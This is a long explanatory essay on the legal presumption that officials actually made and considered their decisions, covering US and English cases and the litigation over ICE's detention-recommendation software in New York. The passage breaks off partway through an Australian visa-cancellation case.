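# The presumption of regularity and how to tell whether an official actually decided

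## What courts presume about official decisions

Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that public officials did their duty properly unless a challenger shows otherwise. Courts apply it mainly in judicial review, where they examine whether an official decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Because of the presumption, a government department does not have to prove in every lawsuit that each document reached the right official. It also usually settles the harder question of whether the official named on a decision actually made it.

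Suppose a letter refuses someone a licence, gives reasons, and bears the signature of the official whom the statute empowers to decide. The signature does not by itself prove that this official made the decision, considered the case, or refused for the reasons given. A deputy without authority may have signed in the official's name. The official may have signed forty letters in an afternoon without opening a file. Or the official may have read the file carefully, refused because of a grudge against the applicant, and then cited a missing document.

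The law treats each failure as a separate ground of complaint. The deputy acted ultra vires (without legal power), so the refusal is invalid. The official with the unopened files was rubber-stamping, or approving a recommendation without considering whether it was right. The official with the grudge gave a pretext. An applicant who has only the letter usually cannot tell whether any of these happened, and under the presumption a court assumes that none did.

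### The maxim and the German patents

The rule comes from the Latin maxim *omnia praesumuntur rite et solemniter esse acta donec probetur in contrarium*, which means that everything is presumed to have been done regularly and with due formality until someone proves the contrary. *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (Gavoor and Platt, 2022) traces the rule from the English Court of King's Bench into American law. In a 1789 prosecution over the killing of a parish constable, the Crown had to show that the man died carrying out his public office, but not that the parish had duly elected him. The court accepted testimony that people generally knew him as the constable as sufficient proof that he held the office.

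Most early uses, like this one, filled small gaps in proof about formalities. A few went further. In 1814 the US Supreme Court applied the presumption to an official's state of mind. An embargo law required a customs collector to detain any vessel he believed was going to evade it, and the Court presumed that the collector had really held that belief.

The modern wording of the presumption comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926). During the First World War, the US government seized chemical patents from their German owners. The president could authorise private sales of such property, and in December 1918 he passed that power to Frank Polk, Counselor for the State Department. Polk signed two orders that let the government's custodian of enemy property sell the patents to a new company, the Chemical Foundation, which paid $271,850 in all. The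 government later sued to undo the sales, arguing among other things that Polk had signed without knowing the material facts.

Two lower courts had already found, after a trial, that nobody had deceived Polk or anyone else, and the Supreme Court accepted the finding. It added the general rule that, "in the absence of clear evidence to the contrary", courts presume that officials have properly discharged their duties. The Court therefore presumed that Polk knew the material facts, and it declined to review whether the reasons stated in his orders were valid. It made the same assumption about the president, who had later ratified the sales. A few pages earlier, it had remarked that no president can exercise all the functions of the office in person.

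Later courts have relied heavily on those lines, probably more than they should. Gavoor and Platt point out that before 1926 a challenger needed only some affirmative showing to rebut the presumption. The word "clear" made the presumption harder to rebut, apparently without the Court noticing, and the older cases it cited do not seem to support the change. Given the trial findings, the Court hardly needed the rule. Courts have since used the presumption in at least fourteen ways, from assuming that an official had authority to act to assuming that an agency has handed over a complete file.

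One reason courts have kept the presumption is workload. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, a paper from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, notes that it stops small procedural errors from paralysing agencies and lets agency heads rely on staff to manage long records. Under the presumption, a court takes the process and the stated reasons as genuine but still asks whether the decision was lawful and reasonable. Another reason is the separation of powers. When the Supreme Court declined in 1940 to examine why a president had changed a tariff rate, it called such probing by judges "a clear invasion of the legislative and executive domains".

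The remaining reason for the presumption is that offices mostly follow their procedures, so a court that assumes they did so in a given case will mostly be right. Workload and the separation of powers support the presumption however an office does its work, but this reason depends on how offices actually behave and weakens if their routine changes.

### Whether the Secretary had read the file

The fullest American argument over whether a named official really decided arose from an order that the Secretary of Agriculture signed in June 1933. The order set the maximum rates that firms could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute allowed such an order only after a "full hearing". The firms alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. The litigation went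 to the Supreme Court four times, and lawyers refer to the decisions by number.

The trial court struck the allegation out. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), known as Morgan I, and ordered the government to answer it. The Secretary had stated in his order that he gave "careful consideration" to the entire record. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that such a statement could not be conclusive, since otherwise an official could meet a statute's conditions "by mere assertion". He concluded that "the one who decides must hear", the line for which the case is known, because the weight courts give to an official's findings rests on the assumption that the official looked at the evidence and reached them conscientiously.

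The duty to hear still allows an examiner to take the testimony and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, as long as the person who makes the findings considers and appraises the evidence that justifies them. If the Assistant Secretary had both heard the argument and made the order, the Court said, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could lawfully delegate the decision to him, that is, pass him the power to make it. But the Assistant Secretary heard the argument and took no responsibility for the order. The Secretary took that responsibility, and the firms said he had heard nothing. The holding is narrower than its famous sentence suggests, because it concerned proceedings that resemble a trial. The Court contrasted these with ordinary executive action, where no such duty to hear applies.

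Henry Wallace, the Secretary, then testified, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), known as Morgan II, records what he said. The transcript ran to about 10,000 pages, with more than 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits. Wallace had "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift", and he read the firms' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home. The department's Bureau of Animal Industry, which had conducted the case against the firms, drafted 180 findings, and he signed them after changing a few rates. Asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he eventually said it expressed his "own independent reactions" to the Bureau staff's findings.

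This was an unusually honest description of how a busy official decides, and the Court was unsure how to treat it. Its opinion in April 1938 assumed that Wallace had understood the evidence well enough, but struck the order down because the firms never had a chance to see and answer the Bureau's proposed findings. A month later, when it refused the government a rehearing, the Court was harsher, saying that Wallace had not made the necessary findings upon his own consideration of the evidence.

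Wallace reopened the case, and in 1939 he set the same rates again for the years in dispute. The firms again questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), known as Morgan IV, Justice Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge about how much of the file he read, and that an official doing similar work deserves the same respect. The opinion is the source of the mental-process rule, under which US courts do not normally question officials about how they reached a decision.

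Morgan I had reasoned that because the Secretary's task was like a judge's, he had to consider the evidence himself. In 1941 the Court quoted that comparison and concluded from it that nobody should ask him whether he had. The Secretary still had to consider the evidence, but challengers mostly lost the most direct way to prove that he hadn't.

That left outside evidence, which Justice Roberts used in his 1941 dissent. He compared the new findings with those of 1933 and noted that, with one immaterial exception, every finding on cost was unchanged "even to the fourth decimal place", although conditions in the trade had changed a great deal. He concluded that Secretary Wallace had not really considered the later years. The majority read the same papers, saw that Wallace had mentioned the changed conditions, and concluded that he had weighed them and kept the rates anyway, which would also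 explain the identical figures.

### The file and the stated reasons

US courts review most federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They base their review on the administrative record, which is the documents and other material that the decision-maker considered. They also judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend it in court with new ones.

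The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) combined this record rule with the presumption of regularity and the mental-process rule. Congress had barred federal money for a highway through a public park unless no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary of Transportation still approved a six-lane interstate through a 342-acre park in Memphis, without any written findings. Local residents and conservation groups argued that he had simply gone along with the city council instead of making his own determination. The government replied with sworn statements, written for the lawsuit, that the Secretary had made the decision. The lower courts accepted the statements and refused to let the challengers question a former official who had taken part in the decision.

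The Supreme Court reversed. It said the Secretary was entitled to the presumption, but the presumption did not shield his decision from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review". The Court treated statements prepared for litigation as after-the-fact rationalisations and required the trial court to review the full record that was before the Secretary when he decided. It also set the rule that still governs when courts may question officials about their decisions. If an agency made findings at the time of its decision, a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before a court will ask how the official reached it. If the agency made no such findings, a court may call the officials to explain the decision, because there may be no other way to review it.

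John Volpe, the Secretary, later answered such questions in a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken out of court. The trial judge admitted it because the department had never filed formal findings, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1972). The journal's digest of the ruling, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1972), says the judge found that Volpe, contrary to his testimony, had not considered alternative routes before he approved the use of the park. A year later, in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1973), the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee wrote that Volpe "had never actually made" the route determination the statute required.

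A cabinet member had announced a decision, the government had filed sworn statements that he had made it, and two courts had accepted those statements, but he had never made it. The challengers could prove this because the department had been careless with its paperwork. If Volpe had signed a page of staff-drafted findings on the day of the announcement, even without reading it, the challengers would have had to show bad faith before they could question him about the decision.

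### A contrived reason

Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, certainly decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, but the dispute was about why. He said the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this explanation. A passage reproduced in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) says that Commerce "went to great lengths to elicit the request" from Justice or any other willing agency, and that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived". According to the Congressional Research Service, the evidence before the agency supported the decision, but the decision was still unlawful because the reason Ross gave was not the actual one. The case went back to the department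 for a truthful explanation.

Chief Justice Roberts based this on the purpose of judicial review. He wrote that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions" (quoted in the Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019), because a court that accepts contrived reasons is performing "an empty ritual". Justice Alito thought the inquiry was improper. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, he wrote that federal judges have no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". His position takes the concern in Morgan IV to its limit. Four justices declined to join the finding of pretext.

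The precedent is also narrower than its language suggests. *The Census and the Constitution* (2020) stresses that the government had conceded in the lower court that proof of pretext would justify sending the case back, so the justices did not have to resolve a dispute on that point. The challengers also had unusually extensive evidence. The trial judge had ordered discovery, the compulsory disclosure of documents and testimony, before they had made the showing that the law requires. The Supreme Court agreed that the order was premature but let the results stand, largely because the government had since accepted that further papers belonged in the record, and those papers showed how small a part the Voting Rights Act had played. Even then, Ross never gave a deposition. The Court remarked, in a passage quoted in Take Care's *Thoughts on the Chief's Strategy in the Census Case*, that it is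 rare to review so extensive a record in a case of this kind, "and it should be".

### Officials who act as the minister

English courts take a different approach to the question of who decided. In 1943 the Court of Appeal heard a challenge from Carltona Ltd, a food manufacturer whose factory the government had requisitioned for the war. The regulations gave the power to requisition to the Commissioners of Works, a body that never met and whose powers a minister exercised in practice. An assistant secretary, a civil servant in the ministry, had handled the matter and signed the requisition letter. The company complained that the people who held the power had never considered its case.

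Lord Greene answered that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally. Officials ordinarily exercise them, and constitutionally an official's decision is the minister's own. Under this Carltona principle, the minister keeps the power and acts through the official, so there is no delegation. An English court usually needs no statute permitting the official to act, whereas American courts have looked for one that lets the named person delegate the power, as one did when the president authorised Polk to act.

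The Carltona principle makes it very hard to complain that the wrong person acted, since almost any suitable official will do, but somebody must still consider the case. Lord Greene's safeguard was political, in that the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do in the minister's name and for choosing someone too junior to be trusted with the work. All of this presupposes a human official whom the minister can instruct, question and remove, and whose judgement the minister can adopt and defend. Carltona treats the minister and the official as one person for legal purposes, so it gives no obvious answer when the work passed from the minister to a computer program and no official weighed the matter.

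### Why the presumption is hard to rebut

Together, the American rules are circular. To rebut the presumption, a challenger needs clear evidence that something went wrong inside the agency. Most such evidence is in the agency's emails, drafts and logs, and in the memories of its staff. The agency compiles the administrative record itself, and courts presume the record is complete. Discovery and depositions could uncover evidence missing from the record, but a challenger may have to rebut the presumption before a court will order them. Kranz observes that litigants do not often have evidence of irregularity "that goes well beyond speculation", and that successful rebuttals have traditionally been rare.

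Each challenger who overcame this circular problem did so because of unusual circumstances. The Kansas City firms questioned Wallace before the mental-process rule existed. The Memphis residents reached Volpe because he had left no findings. The census challengers had an early discovery order, and the government agreed to add to its own file. Kranz lists other possible sources of evidence: public statements by officials that contradict the official explanation, requests under freedom-of-information law, reports by government investigators, resignations in protest, and decisions that came far faster than usual. These depend on someone having talked or on a pattern visible from outside, and a person with a single refusal letter will seldom have either.

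If a bare allegation were enough to make a minister testify, disappointed applicants would routinely make one, and ministers would spend much of their time explaining how they read their files. That is a reason to keep the presumption hard to rebut. But courts so rarely let anyone check how a decision was made that they cannot learn how often the presumption is wrong. Gavoor and Platt would let challengers rebut it on the balance of probabilities, and since 2025 some US judges have become less willing to apply it.

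### When software does the work

The cases so far all assume that if a reasoned decision existed, some person had done the reasoning. This assumption was so safe that no court had reason to state it. Wallace may have read only parts of the transcript, but the men in the Bureau had gone through it and written the 180 findings. A court did not have to look closely at how much the top official had read, because the dispute was over which person had considered the evidence.

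Software removes the assurance that at least one person considered the application. A program can sort applications, recommend outcomes, draft the reasons and send the letter. An official who relies on staff may be relying on people who relied on the program, in which case the sifting by "competent subordinates" that Morgan I allowed may never have taken place. The letter is also weaker evidence than it used to be. When only a person could write two paragraphs answering the points in an application, those paragraphs were reasonable evidence that somebody had read it. A language model can produce them whether or not anyone has. An official may still review and change such a draft line by line, so the presumption will often be true, but the experience that supported it came from offices that worked differently.

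The challenger still bears the burden of proof, meaning the duty to prove a disputed fact and to lose on that point if it is not proved. Overton Park makes that burden heavier in a way the Court could not have foreseen. Findings made at the time of the decision protect an official from questioning unless the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. In 1969 such findings took somebody days of work, and Volpe's department did not produce any. A program can now attach them to every decision with almost no human effort, and an official who approves them unread may be acting in good faith.

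## US immigration appeals and detention software

In two lawsuits, immigration lawyers asked US courts to infer from statistics on an office's decisions that nobody had considered the individual case. A Lebanese asylum seeker relied on the number of cases one official had closed in a single day, and lost in 2003. People detained in New York relied on how often officials had refused over more than six years, and in 2020 they won a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues.

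### Fifty appeals in a day

Marwan Albathani, a Maronite Christian, said he had fled Lebanon because Hezbollah militia members had twice beaten and robbed him. In September 2000 an immigration judge disbelieved him, largely because his account changed from one telling to the next, and ordered him deported. He appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals, the administrative body that reviews such decisions. In April 2002 one Board member rejected the appeal with a standard sentence: "The Board affirms, without opinion, the result of the decision below."

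Judge Lynch's opinion for a federal appeals court in *Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2003) explains where the sentence came from. Three Board members usually reviewed each appeal until 1999, when the Attorney General began to allow one member to affirm alone in certain categories of case. The member had to determine that the result was correct and any errors harmless or immaterial. The appeal also had to fall squarely under existing precedent or raise questions too insubstantial for three members. The rules prohibited the member from explaining further. Since the order approved only the result, a member who thought the immigration judge's reasoning was wrong could still issue the same sentence.

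In February 2002 the Attorney General proposed extending this streamlined review to more kinds of appeal and cutting the Board from 23 members to 11, to clear a backlog by spending less time on each case. The new rules took effect that September. In a brief supporting Albathani, groups of immigration lawyers said the Board had used one-line affirmances sparingly until early 2002, when members who wanted to keep their jobs began hurrying through as many as possible.

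The member who rejected Albathani's appeal reportedly decided more than 50 cases on 31 October 2002. Judge Lynch took that figure from the Los Angeles Times and put the rate at one case every ten minutes over a nine-hour day, which assumes no breaks. The appeal judges, who had gone through Albathani's file themselves, wrote that the record of his hearing "could not be reviewed in ten minutes". Their original opinion added that the case had taken them considerably longer than a day, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *Errata Sheet* removed that remark.

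Judge Lynch still refused to "infer from these numbers alone that the required review is not taking place". The opinion does not name the presumption of regularity, but it uses the same reasoning. The court assumed that the member had carried out the review the regulations required, and left the challengers to prove otherwise. It noted that courts also dispose of appeals in one line when they have too many. Albathani had complained that nobody at the Board considered his appeal. The court reviewed the case itself and said that any lapse by the Board member would have been harmless, because the record contained enough to support the refusal.

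He also relied on the rule that courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave, since the Board had given none. Judge Lynch replied that the rule applies to the agency as a whole, so the immigration judge's reasons were enough. She conceded that the court might be reviewing reasoning that the Board did not share.

The workload figure was weak evidence about Albathani's appeal because the busy day came more than six months after the member rejected it in April. The opinion omits the caseload for that day in April, as well as how many of the 50 cases ended without written reasons and how difficult they were. The member may also have read some of the files earlier in the week and signed the orders together. The lawyers' point about job cuts was stronger than the court acknowledged. Judge Lynch answered that only the 1999 rules governed this appeal, but the plan to shrink the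 Board was already two months old when the member decided it. Even so, a motive to hurry does not prove that the member skipped Albathani's file.

The court was probably right about Albathani's own appeal, but its reasoning raises doubts about the other fifty. It said that the Board must generally review the record even when the immigration judge has disbelieved the applicant. If most hearing records take longer than ten minutes to read, a member who started and finished fifty appeals in one day cannot have reviewed every record.

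Judge Lynch wrote that "this would be a different case" if there were evidence of "systemic violation" of the Board's regulations. The court would then have had to decide whether it could review the choice to streamline an appeal at all, and the government argued that it could not. She did not specify what evidence would be enough, but said that one-line orders and caseload statistics would not be, even together. A later challenger would have needed different evidence, such as a sudden jump in one member's rate of affirmance or a series of plain errors that the member had treated as harmless.

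### The Risk Classification Assessment

The New York challengers had figures on outcomes. Their case concerned people whom US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had arrested and wanted to deport. The law lets ICE detain or release many of these people while an immigration court hears their cases. An officer may release those who show that they are not dangerous and are likely to attend future hearings, and may require a bond of at least $1,500. ICE agreed that officers had to make this choice separately for each person.

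In 2013 ICE began using the Risk Classification Assessment, software that helps its officers make detention decisions. Defense One (2018) lists inputs including a person's criminal history, work status and likelihood of fleeing, and the Bronx Times adds family and community ties. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) lists the fields in each record. The software scored danger to public safety and flight risk separately, and noted special vulnerabilities and whether a statute made detention mandatory. It then gave a recommendation, with a field for a bond amount.

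An ICE officer and a supervisor each recorded whether they agreed with the software's recommendation, and the record ended with a final decision. ICE told the court that the supervisor made that decision and that the software only assisted. Vice, citing a 2015 government review, reported that officers overrode nearly 22% of the software's recommendations in the first year. The figure fell to 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, so the drop may not mean that officers had become more deferential.

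The challengers said in their complaint that the software could originally make four recommendations: release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, and referral to a supervisor. They said that ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, which left detention as the only substantive one. The 2015 date is open to some doubt because, after the 2017 change, an ICE spokesman said in remarks carried by the ABA Journal that the software "can still make recommendations on bond eligibility". But an analysis of ICE's own data suggested that bond recommendations had stopped in about 2015.

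Nobody disputes the removal of "release". The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said it made the change to bring the software into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement that President Trump signed early in 2017. The order called for an end to what it termed "catch and release". After the change, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), an officer who wanted to release someone had to override the recommendation manually.

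### Release rates in New York

In July 2018 the NYCLU requested ICE's records on the software under freedom-of-information law, and had to sue to get them. In February 2020 it joined the Bronx Defenders, a legal-defence organisation, in a class action against ICE's New York office. The named plaintiffs were two detained men, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui Navarro. The Intercept (2020) summed up the allegation as an "algorithmic rubber stamp".

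The main evidence was a statement by David Hausman, a Stanford doctoral student in political science who had analysed the records. Judge Alvin Hellerstein relied on it when he granted the injunction in March 2020, and his *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) reproduces the figures.

| New York decisions | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
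|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,901 (under 2%) |
| All cases: bond set | 1,719 (13%) | 4 (under 0.1%) |
| Low-risk cases: released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low-risk cases: bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Low-risk cases: detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

The low-risk cases are those in which the software rated both danger and flight risk as low. For releases in the later period, Hausman's statement gives the total as 6,788 instead of 6,901. The difference of 113 equals the 109 releases plus the four bonds, so 6,788 was probably the number of people detained. The release rate is under 2% with either total.

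Judge Hellerstein inferred that ICE's New York office had probably adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. ICE objected that the challengers could cite no regulation, letter or memorandum stating this policy. He answered that courts may infer a policy from what an agency does, and cited earlier cases. In one, the Federal Communications Commission had applied a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight. In another, two ICE offices had refused every parole application over eight months, although ICE had earlier granted parole to more than 90% of asylum seekers.

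ICE's main reply was that the policy did not exist. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, stated that officers reviewed each person individually and had good reason to refuse release in most cases. He said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending charges, and that more people nationwide were missing hearings after release. Judge Hellerstein noted that ICE had not shown a sharp change in either figure around 2017, which would be needed to explain a sharp fall in releases. Other evidence suggested that ICE was arresting more people without criminal records. He wrote that ICE could not credibly dispute what "its own data strongly shows".

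The challengers did not need to know how the software calculated its scores. Evans and Koulish say in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that they were the first to make its method public, and their article appeared after the judge had ruled.

### A stricter policy or no decision

Fewer releases might mean only that officers had become stricter. Stricter enforcement was certainly part of the explanation, since the department had openly changed the software to suit a tougher executive order. But the drop in releases doesn't show whether officers still considered each person, because a detention order looks the same in the data whether the officer read the file carefully or not at all.

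ICE could not easily defend a blanket policy, because it had accepted that the law required individual determinations and never argued that officers could lawfully refuse release to everyone. It therefore had to say that officers had weighed each case and almost always reached the same answer.

The share of low-risk people whom ICE released or offered bond fell from 47% to under 4%, which is hard to explain by officers becoming stricter. A stricter officer would probably start by refusing people about whom there was real doubt, and would still release many of those with low scores for both danger and flight. According to the complaint, immigration judges later released about 40% of the people whose bond requests they heard. Those judges often had a lawyer's arguments and more documents, so their rate does not prove that ICE's officers were wrong, but it suggests that many of the people in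 detention had a reasonable case for release.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, a journal article, offers a better test because it uses the suddenness of the 2017 change. The people ICE arrests are unlikely to become much more dangerous at the moment it updates its software, so an immediate drop in releases probably comes from the update. The article estimates that removing the release recommendation cut releases from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%, which means the outcome in roughly one case in twenty depended on whether the software could recommend release. Officers still followed its recommendations to detain at only a slightly lower rate than before.

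Even this does not prove that officers stopped reading files, because they may have taken the update as an instruction from headquarters to be stricter and applied it case by case. The update also cannot fully explain the fall in releases without bond in New York, which was about nine-tenths rather than half. The complaint alleged that the New York office had adopted its own blanket policy at about the same time.

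The objection is partly right, because the New York figures are strong evidence that officers were following a rule but weak evidence about whether they read the files. Somebody had decided to detain nearly everyone, but that decision was not about Jose Velesaca or any other individual. The law required an individual decision, so the challengers only had to show that the rule probably existed. If the law had let ICE set a general policy of detention, the same figures might not have proved anything unlawful.

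ICE released or offered bond to 113 people in the later period, which is also evidence that officers sometimes exercised judgement. Judge Hellerstein allowed for these cases by finding that the policy had "substantially" taken effect. His injunction told the New York office not to apply standards "more stringent or more onerous" than those it had used before 6 June 2017. The injunction was meant to correct greater strictness, so the office could breach it even if officers read every file.

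### One day's workload and years of outcomes

Both sets of challengers used numbers because they had no direct evidence of how officials had handled individual files. Outcomes were better evidence than workload, mainly because they included a comparison. The New York challengers could compare the same office before and after a known date, and could look separately at the people with the strongest claims to release. Albathani's lawyers had no earlier day to compare with 31 October 2002, and did not show that the member had begun to rule differently. A high caseload also leaves much room for an innocent explanation, since a busy official can be fast and still careful.

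The New York office made 6,901 decisions between June 2017 and September 2019, or about eight a day, while the Board member had decided more than fifty alone in one day, so caseload figures would not have revealed a problem in New York. Using a record of outcomes also avoids the mental-process rule, because nobody has to ask officers how they reached their decisions.

The challengers also asked for different remedies. Albathani wanted the court to overturn the decision in his own case, so the court could check his file and call any lapse harmless. The New York class wanted a court to stop a practice. A class member challenging only his own detention would have struggled, because a statute bars courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgement about whether to detain a particular person. In March 2020 an immigration judge refused Velesaca bond because of his two convictions for drink-driving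 offences, and a careful ICE officer might well have detained him from the start. The figures supported an order covering everyone in his position, but they could not show that Velesaca himself should have been released.

The standard of proof also differed. Judge Lynch was giving a final ruling on a deportation order, while Judge Hellerstein had to find only that the challengers were likely to succeed. He said they would also have met a higher standard. His opinion shows that a court can infer a blanket policy from years of outcomes, but the case never reached a final judgment on whether the policy existed.

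### The settlement and the software since 2022

ICE appealed the injunction in July 2020 and withdrew the appeal in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. Two months later the challengers asked the judge to enforce his order. The ACLU said in a press release, *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, that ICE was still using the 2017 version of the software.

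The parties settled in March 2022, and ICE admitted no wrongdoing. For three years, the settlement required ICE's New York office to decide each case individually, normally within 48 hours of an arrest, and barred it from having a blanket policy against release. Officers had to fill in a worksheet for each person, note the considerations that had mattered most, sign it and record the time. ICE also had to remind them that the software "is not the final decisionmaker" and that they could always choose release, even though the software might not recommend it. ICE had to send the challengers' lawyers the worksheets each month and data from the software each quarter.

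The paperwork appears to have changed very little. In March 2025 the lawyers returned to court and said the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Judge Hellerstein later ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. According to Newsday, he cited figures showing that the office had released people in 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4% from March 2022 to February 2025. He wrote that it had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". He ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the challengers' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for each day that ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

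The settlement required each of those refusals to have a worksheet with an officer's signature and reasons. A court looking at one worksheet would probably have presumed that the officer had considered the person it described. Judge Hellerstein had three years of case outcomes and concluded from them that the office was not complying.

It is unclear whether ICE still uses the software in late 2026. The settlement contains the fullest recent official description of it. In March 2022 the software could recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, who would choose between detention and release under supervision, but it could not recommend release outright. ICE probably kept using it until at least early 2025, since the settlement required regular data from it and the lawyers had figures up to that February. But ICE kept the right to change the software at any time.

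The software's recommendation may also matter for fewer people than before. In July 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE issued new guidance on its power to detain people it classes as applicants for admission, and the department said it had "revisited its legal position on detention and release authorities". If ICE treats more people as ineligible for release, its officers will have a choice in fewer cases.

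## Decisions that one named official must make

In New York, any ICE officer could lawfully consider whether to release someone, so the dispute was about whether any of them had. But some statutes reserve a decision to one named official, and then it doesn't matter how carefully somebody else read the file. This can make the question easier to answer, because a court only has to find out what one person did, and sometimes how long that person had the papers.

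### An aide who predicted the answer

In October 1970, US investigators wanted to tap the telephone of Nicholas Giordano, who had sold narcotics to an undercover agent. A 1968 statute let a federal judge approve a wiretap only if the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated, had authorised the application. The prosecutor's application named Will Wilson, an Assistant Attorney General. A letter in Wilson's name said he had reviewed the request and found the necessary grounds. The judge approved the wiretap the same day, and investigators listened until they arrested Giordano and others in November.

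The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Giordano* (1974) describes how this account proved false when the defendants asked the trial court to exclude the recordings. The Attorney General's Executive Assistant, named in Justice Douglas's separate opinion as Sol Lindenbaum, admitted in a sworn statement that he had approved the request himself while the Attorney General, John Mitchell, was away from Washington. Lindenbaum had concluded from his "knowledge of the Attorney General's actions on previous cases" that Mitchell would approve it. He then had Mitchell's initials put on a memorandum directing Wilson to authorise the application.

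Wilson had not reviewed the request either, and he had not signed the letter. Someone in his office added his signature after a more junior official had cleared it. The file therefore contained Mitchell's initials and Wilson's signature, though neither man had looked at the application. The judge who approved the wiretap had no way to tell. The defendants found out because they could challenge the wiretap before trial, and because the question was who had approved it, so nobody had to ask Mitchell about his reasoning, which the mental-process rule normally prevents.

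The government argued that a general statute let the Attorney General delegate any of his functions. The Court agreed that he generally could, but held that Congress had deliberately limited delegation in the wiretap statute. In 1961 the Justice Department had itself asked Congress to shorten the list of officials who could approve wiretaps. A law professor who drafted the bill told a House committee in 1967 that if there was no time to reach the Attorney General, some cases would have to be given up. A Senate report explained that if abuses occurred, "the lines of responsibility lead to an identifiable person". Under the English Carltona principle, a court would instead have started by assuming that the aide's approval was the minister's own.

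Lindenbaum's prediction was probably correct. According to his sworn statement, Mitchell personally approved an extension of the same wiretap three weeks later. But Congress wanted a senior official to consider each request because he would sometimes refuse a wiretap that investigators wanted and a judge would have allowed. An aide who relies on past approvals is unlikely to notice the case his superior would have refused. The same objection applies to software that predicts an official's decision from earlier ones.

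The statute excluded evidence from calls that investigators had "unlawfully intercepted". The government argued that this phrase covered only breaches of the Constitution, and that approval by the wrong official was merely a breach of the statute. The Court held that the phrase also covered breaches of any statutory requirement that directly and substantially served Congress's aim of limiting wiretaps, and that approval by a senior official was central to that aim. The Court also excluded the recordings from the extension, although Mitchell had approved it, because the application relied on what investigators had heard during the first wiretap.

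A companion case, *United States v. Chavez*, separated the decision from the paperwork more clearly. The papers for two wiretaps named the wrong approving official. The US Supreme Court excluded the evidence from the wiretap that Lindenbaum had approved. It let the prosecution use the recordings from the other because Mitchell, who had the authority, had approved it himself, even though the application named Wilson.

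The office had apparently made a routine of what it did in Giordano's case. In its brief in *United States v. Abramson*, the government explained another wiretap in almost the same words, saying that Lindenbaum had reviewed the file and concluded from the Attorney General's earlier decisions that he would approve.

### Seven hundred pages in 43 minutes

In the Australian cases that follow, unlike in Giordano, where the wrong person had decided, the right person had undoubtedly signed, but the challengers said he had not had time to decide.

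Australia's Migration Act lets the immigration minister cancel a person's visa if he reasonably suspects that the person fails a character test and is satisfied that cancellation is in the national interest. The minister must use this power personally, and he does not have to give the person a hearing first. In 2016 Peter Dutton, then the minister, used it against two men whom his department had linked to motorcycle gangs. Mr Carrascalao had come from East Timor at the age of seven and lived in Australia for 41 years. Mr Taulahi had come from Tonga at 12 and ran a business with about 20 employees.

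On the afternoon of 14 December 2016, the Federal Court of Australia set aside the cancellation of both men's visas and ordered their immediate release. Dutton cancelled the visas again that evening, before either man had left detention. The court's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) reconstructs what happened between the order and the new cancellations.

| Time | Event |
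|---|---|
| 4:15 pm | The court sets aside the first cancellations |
| 4:46 pm | Carrascalao's lawyer emails a submission, which officials add to his papers |
| 6:12 pm | Taulahi's lawyer emails a submission, which officials do not notice until the next day |
| 7:37 pm | The department emails the Carrascalao papers, about 370 pages, to the minister's office |
| 7:43 pm | The department emails the Taulahi papers, about 330 pages |
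| 7:49 pm | A member of the minister's staff texts that he should have it "sorted in 40 min" |
| 8:08 pm | The department sends a corrected set of Carrascalao papers |
| 8:18 pm | Dutton cancels Taulahi's visa |
| 8:25 pm | Dutton cancels Carrascalao's visa |

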